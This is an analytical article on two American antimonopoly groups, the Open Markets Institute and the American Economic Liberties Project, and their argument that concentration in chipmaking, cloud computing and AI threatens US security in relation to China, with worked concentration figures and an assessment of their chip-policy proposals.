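# The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project on AI Concentration and China

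## Who are the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project?

The Open Markets Institute (OMI) and the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) are non-profit organisations in Washington, D.C., that campaign against monopoly. The journalist Barry Lynn started OMI in 2010 as a programme at the think tank New America, and has run it as an independent body since 2017. Sarah Miller, previously Lynn's deputy, launched AELP in February 2020. Much of their work concerns industries other than artificial intelligence (AI). AELP has specialists in airlines, health care and utilities, and OMI runs programmes on farming and transport. Both now also work on AI and the chips it runs on. They argue that a handful of companies control too much of chip production, cloud computing and AI, and that this makes the United States less secure. They also reject the claim that the government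 must shield large technology firms from antitrust law (the American name for competition law) so that the country can compete with China.

### The break with New America

Lynn edited a business magazine before he became a campaigner. Mullins (2019), in *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money*, traces Lynn's interest in monopoly to 1999, when an earthquake in Taiwan cut off semiconductor exports and computer plants in Texas and California shut down. Lynn later developed a theory of chokepoints, which are places, plants or companies that a whole production system depends on and that nobody can quickly replace. The Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Barry Lynn* page lists three books, from *End of the Line* (2005) to *Liberty from All Masters* (2020).

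The programme at New America was small and underfunded. Lynn had no business donors and supported himself partly by writing for American Airlines' in-flight magazine. That changed slowly during the 2010s and then abruptly in the summer of 2017, when the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion and Lynn published a statement praising the decision. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and chairman of New America until the previous year, complained to its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. Hackett (2017), in *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, put New America's income from Google and Schmidt in the millions of dollars. Lynn lost his job, and nine colleagues left with him.

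The two sides gave different accounts of the split. Lynn wrote in the *Washington Post* that New America pushed his team out two days after the statement, following specific threats from Google to withdraw its money. New America answered that he had failed to be a team player and that his opinions had been well known for years, Fortune (2017) reported. Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* reports that Slaughter and Schmidt both denied that Schmidt's displeasure played any part. Slaughter also called the original *New York Times* story "false", then retreated from that charge in a long post, as Politico noted. The timing and the retreat favour Lynn's version, but the explicit threat is his own allegation, and he was himself a source for the *Times* story. The publicity helped him, and the day after the split became public, Open Markets relaunched as an independent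 organisation, working out of rented desks.

### How AELP grew out of OMI

AELP began with OMI's help. In Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, Lynn said that OMI had supported the new group's development and described AELP's purpose as "running tough campaigns against powerful corporations". Grantable's *American Economic Liberties Project*, a compilation of tax filings, lists a $370,000 grant from OMI in 2020.

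Several people moved from OMI to AELP. Matt Stoller, who wrote *Goliath*, a history of American monopoly, was a senior fellow at OMI until November 2019 and now directs AELP's research. Nidhi Hegde, AELP's executive director, was OMI's chief operating officer. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, sat on OMI's board and is now a senior adviser to AELP. Miller led AELP until March 2023 and remains on its board. Lynn is still OMI's executive director.

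The two groups are also linked through government. Lina Khan joined Lynn's team as a recent graduate and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Miller was her chief of staff there. At least four other people on the American Economic Liberties Project staff list worked at the commission, including Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner. The two groups are therefore only partly outsiders, because for some years their alumni held the offices that the groups had been lobbying.

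Both groups say that they take no money from corporations. OMI is funded entirely by donations, and in 2024 it received $2.87 million and spent $3.92 million, according to ProPublica's *Open Markets Institute*, a digest of its tax returns. Its income was highest in 2019, at $5.04 million. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant to OMI was worth $715,000 over two years, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets* grant $300,000; both terms ended in the autumn of 2026. AELP received $9.0 million from 20 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024, by Grantable's count. The Sandler Foundation gave by far the most, at $2.75 million. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Economic Liberties Project* grant of October 2024 added $800,000 for one year.

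The two groups' donors overlap heavily. Hewlett, Ford, Omidyar, Kauffman and Nathan Cummings have all funded both. The Hewlett fortune came from Hewlett-Packard and the Omidyar fortune from eBay. The donor list published by the Open Markets Institute (2021) has anonymous entries in four of its five size bands, including one gift of at least a million dollars. Outsiders have only OMI's word that none of these anonymous donors is a corporation.

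### The antimonopoly school

Both groups belong to what its members call the antimonopoly school. They hold that law should limit concentrated private power to protect liberty and security as well as to keep prices low. They see this as a revival of an older view. In their reading, the Americans who wrote the first antitrust laws wanted to protect self-government and independent business, and cheap goods were only one of several aims.

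Their opponents defend the consumer welfare standard, under which judges assess a company's conduct mainly by its effect on prices, output and quality. Its best-known advocate was Robert Bork, a law professor who argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that economic efficiency was the true goal of the antitrust statutes. Politicians in both parties and the courts accepted his argument, and it has dominated American antitrust practice since about 1980.

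A 1960s grocery merger case shows how much the two approaches differ. In *United States v. Von's Grocery*, the Justice Department sued to undo the merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had 7.5 per cent of the local market, and won. (Mullins mistakenly attributes the suit to the FTC.) An antimonopoly judge can defend that result. The Supreme Court noted that the number of single-store grocers in the city had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, and it read the statute as an instruction to stop such a trend before a few chains controlled the market.

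A judge who applied the consumer welfare standard would almost certainly allow the merger. Rivals kept 92.5 per cent of sales, so a chain that raised its prices would have lost its shoppers, and a bigger chain might have bought its stock more cheaply. The increase in concentration was also small. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when there is only one seller. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. The merging firms had a combined share of 7.5 per cent, so the index could rise by at most about 28 points (2 × 3.75 × 3.75), which would happen if they were the same size. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, which were stricter than the ones they replaced, officials presume harm only if the index rises by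 more than 100 points.

In a 2017 law review article, "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", Khan argued that because Amazon often lowers prices, a test built around prices misses the ways it can use its power to damage competitors and the wider economy. The article made her famous and also drew criticism. Joshua Wright, a conservative law professor, derided the movement as "Hipster Antitrust". Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that Lynn wanted antitrust law to cure political problems it was never designed to address, such as corporate influence over Congress.

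Hovenkamp's objection matters for the argument about security. A market with one excellent, inexpensive supplier can pass a price test even if a war or an earthquake could suddenly stop that supplier. The antimonopoly school sees this as a gap in the test. Someone who shares Hovenkamp's view can accept that the danger is real and still say it should be addressed through defence procurement or industrial subsidy, not by judges in merger cases.

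### What an AI system depends on

Claims about concentration in AI refer to several different businesses, arranged in layers that each depend on the one below. The bottom layer is chip design. Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The leading designer is Nvidia, a fabless firm, meaning it owns no chip factory and pays another company to make its chips.

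That other company is a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. A foundry builds circuits on silicon discs in hundreds of steps, using machines that few suppliers can make. An advanced plant costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to complete.

Finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. Few AI developers own enough of these, so most use cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage from companies that do, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Developers need this computing power to train a model, which involves running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They also need it for inference, which is answering users' requests, for as long as anyone uses the model. Chatbots, search tools and agents (programs that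 carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are products built on these models.

A market share describes only one layer of the AI industry. Nvidia and TSMC both dominate their fields, but Nvidia is TSMC's customer, and a new rival to Nvidia would not make chip manufacturing any safer if it also used TSMC, as AMD and Google do. Some companies also work in several layers at once. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its own search engine and phones. Anthropic, which competes with Gemini, has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). Google is also one of Anthropic's investors.

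### The main documents

The two groups have made their case on AI, chips and national security in a fairly small number of places:

- 2020: *Tech Monopolies Are the Reason the US Now Has a TikTok Problem*, an article by Lucas Kunce. ProMarket's *Lucas Kunce* page gives his post as national security director of AELP and his earlier career as 13 years as a Marine officer.
- 15 November 2023: Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), its first major report on AI and monopoly.
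- February 2024: AELP's paper on chips and American industrial policy.
- June 2024: Lynn's testimony to the US Senate.
- 15 March 2025: Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), addressed to the White House science office, which was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan.
- 12 December 2025: American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), a statement against an executive order that challenged state AI laws.
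- 4 August 2026: American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026), an outsider's submission to the appeal court in the government's search case against Google.
- Current: OMI's Applied AI Project, which Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* describes, with work on cloud computing, AI agents and journalism.

OMI has published more on AI than AELP, and more recently. AELP's two recent items are a press statement defending the right of states to regulate AI and a court brief about Google's payments to make Gemini the default assistant on other companies' phones. Both concern domestic issues, and neither the statement nor AELP's press release about the brief mentions China. In November 2026, OMI released *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, on the danger that a few companies will control AI agents. OMI has also added to the companies it targets.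 In December 2023, both groups signed a letter (Tech Oversight Project, 2023) that treated OpenAI and Anthropic as young companies in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon were buying influence. OMI's Applied AI page now lists OpenAI and Anthropic alongside those three and Meta as the powerful corporations leading the change.

### Washington, Brussels and American factories

The groups agree on enough to sign the same letters, but their emphasis differs. The Open Markets Institute works in Brussels as well as Washington. In its March 2025 submission, it called itself a transatlantic organisation, objected to the administration's focus on American dominance of the world AI market, and welcomed cooperation among the American, British and European competition authorities. It also writes detailed work for European lawmakers. Its *Reports & White Papers* page for 2026 includes a plan for a "sovereign"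 European cloud market and two policy briefs on EU technology law, all within eight months.

AELP focuses more on American production. Its work on chips concerns industrial policy, meaning the use of public money and rules to build up particular industries at home. Lori Wallach, a veteran of congressional fights over trade agreements, runs its trade programme, Rethink Trade. In August 2026 AELP criticised the Trump administration because industrial employment had fallen by 75,000 since the president's return to office and the deficit in manufactured goods had grown.

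OMI's position contains a tension that AELP's largely avoids. In Washington, OMI presents its programme as a way to secure American leadership and national security. In Brussels, it advises Europeans on how to depend less on foreign digital infrastructure, whose largest suppliers are American. The two positions are consistent if the danger is reliance on a few companies, whatever their nationality, but they are harder to reconcile if success is measured by America's lead over China, because European customers help pay for that lead.

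## How does concentration become a security danger, on Barry Lynn's account?

Lynn (2024), in *A Political Economics of Security, Stability, and Peace*, told a Senate subcommittee that American industry once had internal barriers that kept local accidents from spreading. Changes in antitrust, trade and finance policy from 1981 on removed those barriers. As a result, a fire or earthquake in one place can stop factories on the other side of the world, and a hostile government can do the same on purpose.

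### Compartments and the Rule of Four

In Lynn's account, each industrial country made most of its own cars, metals, chemicals and electronics for most of the twentieth century. Several companies there competed in each product, and most made their own components. They often split production of a key component between two or more factories. If a plant burned down, the damage affected only one company in one country, and competitors could help it recover. No foreign government controlled enough of the supply of any vital product to make threats.

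Lynn regards this as deliberate policy. In the 1950s, for example, the Pentagon pushed defence and electronics companies to build plants in southern and western states, beyond the range of Soviet bombers. The United States had bombed ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt in 1943 to try to paralyse German industry. The results were limited, partly because Germany then dispersed its production.

Lynn uses the term "Rule of Four" for officials' past practice of trying to ensure that at least four corporations competed to make any particular product. No statute required this. *Built to Break* (Lynn 2012) puts the number at "three or four" and describes how IBM dominated computers while the government was suing it. The rule is best read as an enforcement goal that some markets never met.

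The Rule of Four is also less strict than it sounds. Four equal firms give an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and the 2023 merger guidelines treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A merger between two of the four would add 1,250 points, so officials applying those guidelines would also presume harm. The rule would make more difference where a company became dominant by growing, as TSMC did, because merger rules do not apply to growth.

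### Six changes in policy

Lynn blames six changes, which administrations of both parties made in the 1980s and 1990s:

- In 1981 antitrust officials adopted the consumer welfare standard.
- They dropped the Rule of Four and used economic models to judge how much concentration was efficient.
- The 1994 Uruguay Round trade agreement, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) that followed it, let governments and companies gather key links of world production inside one country.
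- Washington stopped requiring companies that control essential networks and infrastructure to treat all customers alike.
- Companies began paying executives in stock options, which tied managers to shareholders.
- A 1996 securities law lifted limits on the money a single fund could raise from institutional investors, which helped private equity funds to grow.

TSMC, Lynn's main example, fits this list badly. It grew with the backing of the Taiwanese government, without American mergers, and Taiwan joined the WTO only in 2002. American inaction is a more plausible cause. In 1986, Japanese companies took 75 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. The Reagan administration responded with tariffs, quotas and a subsidised research consortium. Lynn credits these measures with moving production to South Korea, Taiwan and Germany as well as back to the United States.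 Washington made no similar effort when contract chip manufacturing became concentrated in Taiwan a decade later.

### The Taiwan earthquake of 1999

Lynn first became interested in monopoly because of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 that struck Taiwan on 21 September 1999. Lynn told the senators that computer assembly plants around the world began to shut down within days of the earthquake. Americans then learned that TSMC had put almost all the world's capacity for certain chips into a few foundries in one city, Hsinchu. *Built to Break* adds that the foundries escaped damage and the interruption lasted about a week, but it left many electronics producers in disorder for months.

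Reports from the time support Lynn's account of the foundries. TSMC (1999) announced on the day of the earthquake that its buildings, water and power systems had withstood it. A lack of electricity held up production. Semiconductor Digest reported that TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on the third day and full power on the fifth. Its output was at 20 per cent on the fifth day and 90 per cent on the eighth. UMC (1999), a rival foundry in the same city, had 90 per cent of its machines running by 27 September and expected to lose about a quarter of that month's revenue.

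The effects on customers look milder than Lynn suggests. Moore (1999), in *Dell 3Q to feel pinch*, reported that Dell was paying up to 25 per cent more for memory chips, that Compaq could not fill all its orders, and that AMD had made 150,000 fewer motherboards than it would normally expect. But analysts told Tech Monitor that the typical manufacturer was briefly short of only 5 to 10 per cent of its supplies, and that the scarce parts had been hard to get since July. Spot prices for memory passed $20 two days after the earthquake but soon fell to $10. Neither Moore nor Tech Monitor mentions an assembly plant closing. Some plants may well have stopped briefly, but the trade press described late orders and more expensive parts. Lynn himself has been cautious about the scale of such events. In *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014), he and the engineer Yossi Sheffi wrote that the global economy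 had not yet experienced a systemic supply chain disruption.

Chipmakers have since become much better at surviving earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.4 shock in April 2024, TSMC restored as much as 80 per cent of its capacity within ten hours, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. Hutcheson, in *Taiwan's Earthquake*, compared several past disasters and found that chip prices rose by an average of 2.2 per cent in the month of the event. This is good evidence that an ordinary earthquake will not bring down the electronics industry, but it has little bearing on a blockade, which lasts as long as the blockading government wants.

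### The fault lies in the structure

Lynn takes a central principle from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* argues that serious accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems with little slack. Because nobody can prevent every fire, flood or strike, Lynn blames the people who arranged the system when a small accident causes a huge shutdown. He told the Senate that "fragility is proof of bad engineering," and he attributes bad engineering to bad law.

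Lynn's best evidence is a pair of shutdowns in the Japanese car industry. In February 1997 a fire at the supplier Aisin Seiki destroyed the machines that made a brake valve for Toyota. Toyota stopped production within hours and fell some 70,000 vehicles behind, but Nissan, Honda and Mazda carried on because they used other suppliers. In July 2007 an earthquake wrecked production at Riken, a small maker of piston rings. Toyota and eleven other car and truck makers stopped, because all twelve bought the same $3 part from one complex of factories.

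Lynn attributes such failures to many carmakers depending on one supplier, whereas many commentators blame just-in-time manufacturing, in which companies hold almost no stock. He notes that Toyota already worked that way in 1997, and that by 2007 more carmakers depended on a single supplier. The comparison is persuasive, though a footnote in the same article weakens it. Many assembly plants in the United States also used Riken's rings, but they escaped because the rings travelled by sea for two to three weeks, and those in transit served as extra stock. Larger stocks can therefore protect a factory even when its supplier has no rival, and they are usually cheaper than a second plant.

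### What China could do by closing its own borders

Lynn argues that China could cut off essential supplies without the invasion or blockade that most discussion of the danger to Taiwan's chips assumes. He told the Senate that China could interrupt these supplies in almost every country by shutting its own borders, and that the loss of normal trade could bring a "sudden widescale cascading collapse" of American industry and finance.

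Lynn does not estimate how fast this would happen or how long China could bear it. A complete closure would deprive China of its export income and of imported fuel and food. Selective cut-offs are more likely and have happened before. Lynn cites 2010, when China stopped selling rare earth metals to Japan during a dispute over islands. *Chained to China* (2025), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a more recent case in which China held back magnets, threatening American production of cars, defence products, medical devices and spacecraft. Washington limited its response because it feared further escalation. This case supports Lynn's point about coercion but does not show that a general collapse would follow.

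### Who owns the plants, and where they stand

OMI tends to treat concentrated ownership and concentrated location as one problem. In *Identifying Bottlenecks in the Supply Chains of Key Sectors*, the introduction to a report OMI sent to the Commerce Department, the researcher Garphil Julien credits the United States and the EU with starting to redistribute industrial capacity, but says a real solution means breaking up "monopolistic control over key production systems at home and abroad".

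An example shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose four plants each make a quarter of the world's supply of some component, and none has spare capacity. Each company runs its own software in all its plants. The table shows the share of world output that each event would stop.

| Event | Four firms in one city | One firm with plants in four regions | Four firms in four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
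| Earthquake in one region | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Fault in one firm's software | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| One owner refuses to supply | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| A government seals off one region | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Antitrust law can help with the software fault and the owner's threat. If a court broke the single firm into four, the possible loss would fall from 100 to 25 per cent without any new construction, provided the new companies did not all keep using the same software. A breakup would not protect the four firms in one city from an earthquake or a blockade. They need plants elsewhere, which would take years to build and probably require public money.

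Lynn argues that corporate concentration can lead to geographic concentration, because a company without rivals can put all its capacity wherever it likes. Open Markets Institute's *Barry Lynn Testifies at USTR Hearing on Supply Chain Resilience* summarises his view that corporate control has led to regional concentration. This has sometimes happened. From 2003, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC merged their production of car microcontrollers into one main factory under a company called Renesas, and when the 2011 earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, carmakers around the world ran short of the chips. If a competition authority had blocked the merger, several plants might have stayed in operation.

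Hsinchu is a different case, because TSMC owned only six of the 28 chip plants in the city's industrial park in 1999, and its competitor UMC lost power at the same time. Lynn's founding example is thus mainly about location, and stricter merger control there would have made little difference. Geology also limits what merger control can do. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* counts 30 early-stage inputs to chipmaking for which the United States gets at least half its imports from a single country, mainly because few countries mine or refine the raw materials.

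### RAND's exercise on Taiwan

Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) examined the problem of location directly in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*. Their employer, RAND, does much of its research for the Pentagon. They split people from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips into three teams, and asked each team to respond to a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China places Taiwan under a "quarantine", inspects its sea and air cargo, and forbids it to sell advanced chips to the United States.

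The exercise then followed two paths. In one, Taiwan accepts unification, and China's share of making high-end logic chips (the processors that do a device's computing) rises from 2 to 43 per cent. In the other, Taiwan refuses and, hoping to appease China, halts exports of these chips to everyone. China responds by restricting Taiwan's fuel supply, and all the island's chip factories stop.

The teams found no good response to either. They could give in to China or accept years of economic damage, because the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's output, even on optimistic assumptions. Officials suggested stockpiling chips, but companies design advanced chips for particular products, so one cannot replace another. When unification was peaceful, the industry team wanted to keep trading with the factories under Chinese control and saw American government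 action as the larger risk.

The game's design made a bleak result likely, because the organisers ruled out war in advance and had no team playing China. An earlier game run by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, had included Chinese and Taiwanese teams. Martin and colleagues also did no detailed economic modelling, so their warning of a global depression is a judgement. The time needed to build new plants is firmer evidence, and it supports Lynn's view that governments must act before a crisis.

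RAND and Lynn disagree about the causes of TSMC's dominance. Martin and colleagues attribute it to technical skill, patient investment, state support and ordinary market forces. They want TSMC to move some production out of Taiwan, which they note would not require a transfer of ownership.

### Cost and the fear of war

Extra plants cost money, and after the 1997 fire Toyota reviewed its reliance on single suppliers and kept it because the savings outweighed the loss. Lynn replies that such calculations leave out the public. Once all competitors share a supplier, its failure puts none of them at a disadvantage, so none has much reason to pay for a backup. He quotes an executive with a large factory in Guangdong who was not worried about a disaster there because "all our competitors would be in the same position". This is a good argument for a legal rule, but it doesn't settle how much to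 spend on backups.

Lynn also claims that reorganisation "will pay for itself" by making industry more competitive and inventive, but he gives no figures. A simple example gives reason for caution. Suppose each region has a 2 per cent chance of a disabling earthquake in any year, independently of the others. The average loss is then 2 per cent of output a year, whether four plants are in one city or spread across four regions. Spreading them out raises the chance that at least one plant stops from 2 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, but cuts the chance that all four stop from one in 50 to about one in six million.

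That exchange is worth making only where a total loss would be intolerable. Brookings (2025) proposes a similar test, under which a supply chain is a matter of national security if an adversary could quickly threaten lives, defence or essential industries by disrupting it, no substitute is available, and new capacity would come too late. The Hoover Institution added in 2026 that voters will accept only a limited loss of efficiency for the sake of security. Lynn's testimony is partly consistent with this position. He asks Congress for a "hierarchy of threats" to guide spending, although he insists that there is never a reason for an industry to depend on a single point of failure.

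Lynn disputes the columnist Thomas Friedman's 2005 argument that two countries in the same major supply chain would never fight each other because both would lose too much. He replies that fear of loss cannot prevent an earthquake, that terrorists or political factions may want disruption, and that one-sided dependence can tempt a government into aggression, as Germany's reliance on Russian gas tempted Vladimir Putin. Martin and colleagues point out that people made similar predictions before the First World War, though they suspect that the idea was premature rather than wrong.

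Another of Lynn's examples is from 1956, when the Eisenhower administration forced Britain, France and Israel to abandon their invasion of Egypt by threatening the British pound and Western Europe's oil. As Lynn says, dependence gave Washington power over its allies, though in this case it used that power to end a war.

The outcome for Taiwan depends on which side could endure a break in trade longer. Martin and colleagues expect that moving some chip production elsewhere would make the United States and its allies more willing to support the island, which would help deter China. The move could also have the opposite effect, because the United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan's factories if it no longer needed them.

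## What do the two groups say about chips, cloud computing and AI, and what would they change?

In AELP's February 2024 plan for American chipmaking, *Reshoring and Restoring*, Achilles, Peinert and Rangel (2024) advised the Commerce Department on how to use the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided more than $50 billion for chip factories and research in the United States. They supported the subsidies but doubted that money alone would keep production in the country, because they saw two separate problems. TSMC had little competition in making the most advanced processors. Older, simpler chips had many producers but thin profits, and subsidised Chinese factories threatened to drive the American ones out of business.

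### How concentrated chipmaking is

Achilles and colleagues put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 58 per cent and Samsung's at 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, and give an HHI of 3,621. That HHI is correct, since TSMC and Samsung contribute 58² + 12² = 3,508 points and the smaller foundries listed in Evertiq's *Top 10 foundries experience 7.9% QoQ growth in 3Q23* account for the rest. The same calculation gives about 5,350 for the second quarter of 2026, using the shares and revenues in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

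| Foundry | Share, Q3 2023 | Squared | Share, Q2 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 57.9% | 3,352 | 72.5% | 5,256 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 12.4% | 154 | 5.9% | 35 |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 6.2% | 38 | 3.2% | 10 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 6.0% | 36 | 3.9% | 15 |
| SMIC (China) | 5.4% | 29 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Next five together | 6.9% | 11 | 5.5% | 8 |
| HHI | | 3,621 | | about 5,350 |

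Concentration has thus risen by almost half since AELP's paper. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's market share at 73 per cent for the same quarter of 2026. The ten largest foundries nearly doubled their combined revenue between the two dates, and TSMC took about nine-tenths of the increase. Samsung and GlobalFoundries earned less than in 2023. Intel's foundry business, ninth in 2023, has dropped out of the top ten.

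The index only loosely measures the problem that worries AELP most, because it covers all contract manufacturing, old chips as well as new, and leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself. For the most advanced chips, Achilles and colleagues count companies instead. Engineers name each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more circuits in the same space. Eight companies could make 32/28nm chips, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips at 7nm and below.

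### Did business practices cause it?

AELP's boldest claim is that this concentration resulted from "business practices, not economies of scale". Achilles and colleagues point out that the number of independent American chipmakers fell by 44 per cent between 2010 and 2020, almost entirely through acquisitions. They also cite restrictive contracts at Broadcom and aggressive patent licensing at Qualcomm. A trial court found Qualcomm's licensing unlawful, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2020.

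Most of this evidence concerns companies that design chips. It may help explain why Broadcom has few rivals in networking, but it does not explain why other foundries fell behind TSMC. The exception is Apple's reported purchase of all TSMC's 3nm capacity for 2023, which kept Apple's competitors waiting and gave TSMC a guaranteed customer. But Samsung had launched 3nm chips before TSMC, so customers shut out by Apple could try Samsung instead.

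Scale also plays a large part in the paper's own history of chipmaking. According to the paper, the high cost of leading-edge factories "priced out all but a few" of the biggest integrated companies, and AMD gave up its factories in 2009 for lack of funding. Intel had both factories and money, but it shipped the 10nm chips it had promised for 2016 only in 2021, for reasons unrelated to abuse by a competitor.

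Achilles and colleagues answer that American chip companies could have afforded to build factories. Nine of them spent $239 billion on dividends and share buybacks over five years, enough for about 24 new factories. But four of the nine were fabless, meaning they designed chips and had other companies make them, and the average payout was about $5.3 billion a year per company. TSMC announced in 2021 that it would invest $100 billion over three years, about six times that rate. A typical company that put its entire payout into factories would still have invested far less than TSMC, which is consistent with economies of scale in chipmaking.

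Apple is better evidence for AELP. Achilles and colleagues add $458 billion for its payouts, which brings the total to $698 billion. The buybacks and dividends in their footnote, $367 billion and $71 billion, add up to only $438 billion, but even that would have covered TSMC's investment several times over. Apple could have paid for a rival foundry, though Intel's experience suggests that money might not have bought the necessary skill.

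### The comparison with memory chips

AELP also argues that memory chips are about as difficult and expensive to make as advanced processors, yet the memory market is "intensely competitive". Memory companies generally design and make their own chips. Achilles and colleagues conclude that a competitive market would force processor companies to do the same.

By their own measure, though, memory is highly concentrated. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate DRAM. If three firms share a whole market, the HHI cannot be lower than 3 × 33.3² = 3,333, close to the foundry figure that AELP finds alarming. Seven of the nine American DRAM makers had left the business by 1986. The paper acknowledges that memory also differs from processors because memory chips are standardised, so a buyer can replace one company's product with another's.

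AELP described thin margins in memory during what its paper calls the industry's worst slump since 2001. In 2026 shortages are widespread, and the five largest makers of flash memory increased their revenue by 77 per cent in a single quarter (NewMaxx, 2026, *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ*). Nobody can build factories that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices or a different mix of products. The comparison does establish the narrower but useful point that a chip market with enormous fixed costs can support three producers in two countries.

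### Remedies for advanced chips

AELP wants four independent companies to make leading-edge processors, all with factories in the United States. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would give larger grants to the weaker foundries than to TSMC, which has its own profits and can ask Apple for help. The four-company goal is close to the Rule of Four that Lynn describes. Achilles and colleagues write that research shows four competitors to be ideal, but they cite no such research.

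Foundry market shares understate how far the technology has spread. Intel and Samsung each had a 2nm product on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were Intel's own laptop processor and Samsung's own phone processor. AELP's goal requires companies that can make such chips in volume for other designers, and TSMC still does most of that work.

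Compulsory dual-sourcing is meant to create the missing demand. Congress would require the largest fabless firms to divide their orders between at least two foundries and, ideally, to buy 30 per cent of their worldwide volume from American factories. The second foundry could then count on enough orders to pay for its next generation of equipment. The Pentagon set a precedent by requiring dual-sourcing when it was the chip industry's main customer. AMD later got its big break in 1976 as Intel's second source for processors.

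If customers moved 30 per cent of TSMC's present business to Samsung, TSMC's share would fall to about 51 per cent, Samsung's would rise to about 28 per cent, and the HHI would drop from 5,350 to about 3,400. Even after that large drop, the market would be only a little less concentrated than it was when AELP wrote its paper.

This is difficult because foundries use different processes, and engineers must adapt a design for each one. Achilles and colleagues mention an estimate of more than $500 million for designing a single 5nm chip. A second version would add a smaller cost, and customers would have to accept small differences between chips sold under one name. The security case also depends on the requirement to buy from American factories. Without it, a company could satisfy the rule for some of its chips by using TSMC and UMC, whose main plants are both in Taiwan.

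AELP also wants the FTC to help decide who gets subsidies. Officials would consider whether an applicant had bought and closed cheaper competitors, broken antitrust law or planned more acquisitions. Successful applicants would have to renounce exclusive dealing and similar practices, and license their patents fairly. But Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm generally do not receive the grants, so these conditions would have little effect on the companies whose conduct AELP criticises most. Achilles and colleagues recognise this weakness, which is one reason they ask for legislation on dual-sourcing.

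They also propose a limit on payouts to shareholders. For each recipient, the minimum ratio of investment to payouts would be:

(average yearly investment + 2 × CHIPS funds) : average yearly payouts

In their example, a company that has been investing $25 million a year and paying out $50 million a year receives $25 million in subsidies. Its ratio of investment to payouts would have to rise from 1:2 to 75:50, or 3:2. The formula is flawed because it adds a yearly amount to the total grant. If the company received the same grant in five yearly instalments of $5 million, and officials counted only one instalment, the required ratio would be 35:50. Congress would need to specify whether to count the whole grant or one year's instalment.

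### Older chips and the device fee

Older chips, which the industry calls mature-node, control car brakes, household appliances and much of an iPhone. They became scarce during the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled their orders when sales collapsed, electronics companies took the production slots, and the carmakers had to wait when demand returned. Few companies want to build new factories for such cheap chips, which they have traditionally made in old plants that had already paid for themselves.

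Achilles and colleagues expected China to fill the gap and then sell its surplus abroad at prices American factories could not match. They trace part of the danger to US export controls, which cut China off from advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022. China responded by expanding production of older chips, which the controls did not cover. Ordinary anti-dumping duties would do little, because most Chinese chips enter the United States inside finished phones and computers.

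AELP therefore proposes charging manufacturers $10 to $20 on every finished device they sell in the United States for $300 or more, unless they buy at least 30 per cent of their chips, measured by value added, from American factories. The money would support domestic producers during downturns.

Suppose a phone contains $80 worth of chips, so its maker must buy $24 worth from American factories to avoid the fee. If those chips cost a quarter more than foreign ones, the maker would pay an extra $6 and save at least $10. A $10 fee would be enough to make it switch as long as American chips cost less than about 42 per cent more. But the maker could also meet the target with one expensive processor from TSMC's factory in Arizona and keep buying all its older, mature-node chips from China. AELP would need a separate quota for mature-node chips to close this loophole.

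The glut that AELP feared is not visible in 2026. TrendForce reports that capacity for some older processes is tight and that customers are buying early because they expect prices to rise. SMIC has grown quickly, with revenue up 20 per cent in one quarter, but it has done so in a market that is short of chips. AELP's proposal allows for such swings, since officials could raise the fee during a surplus.

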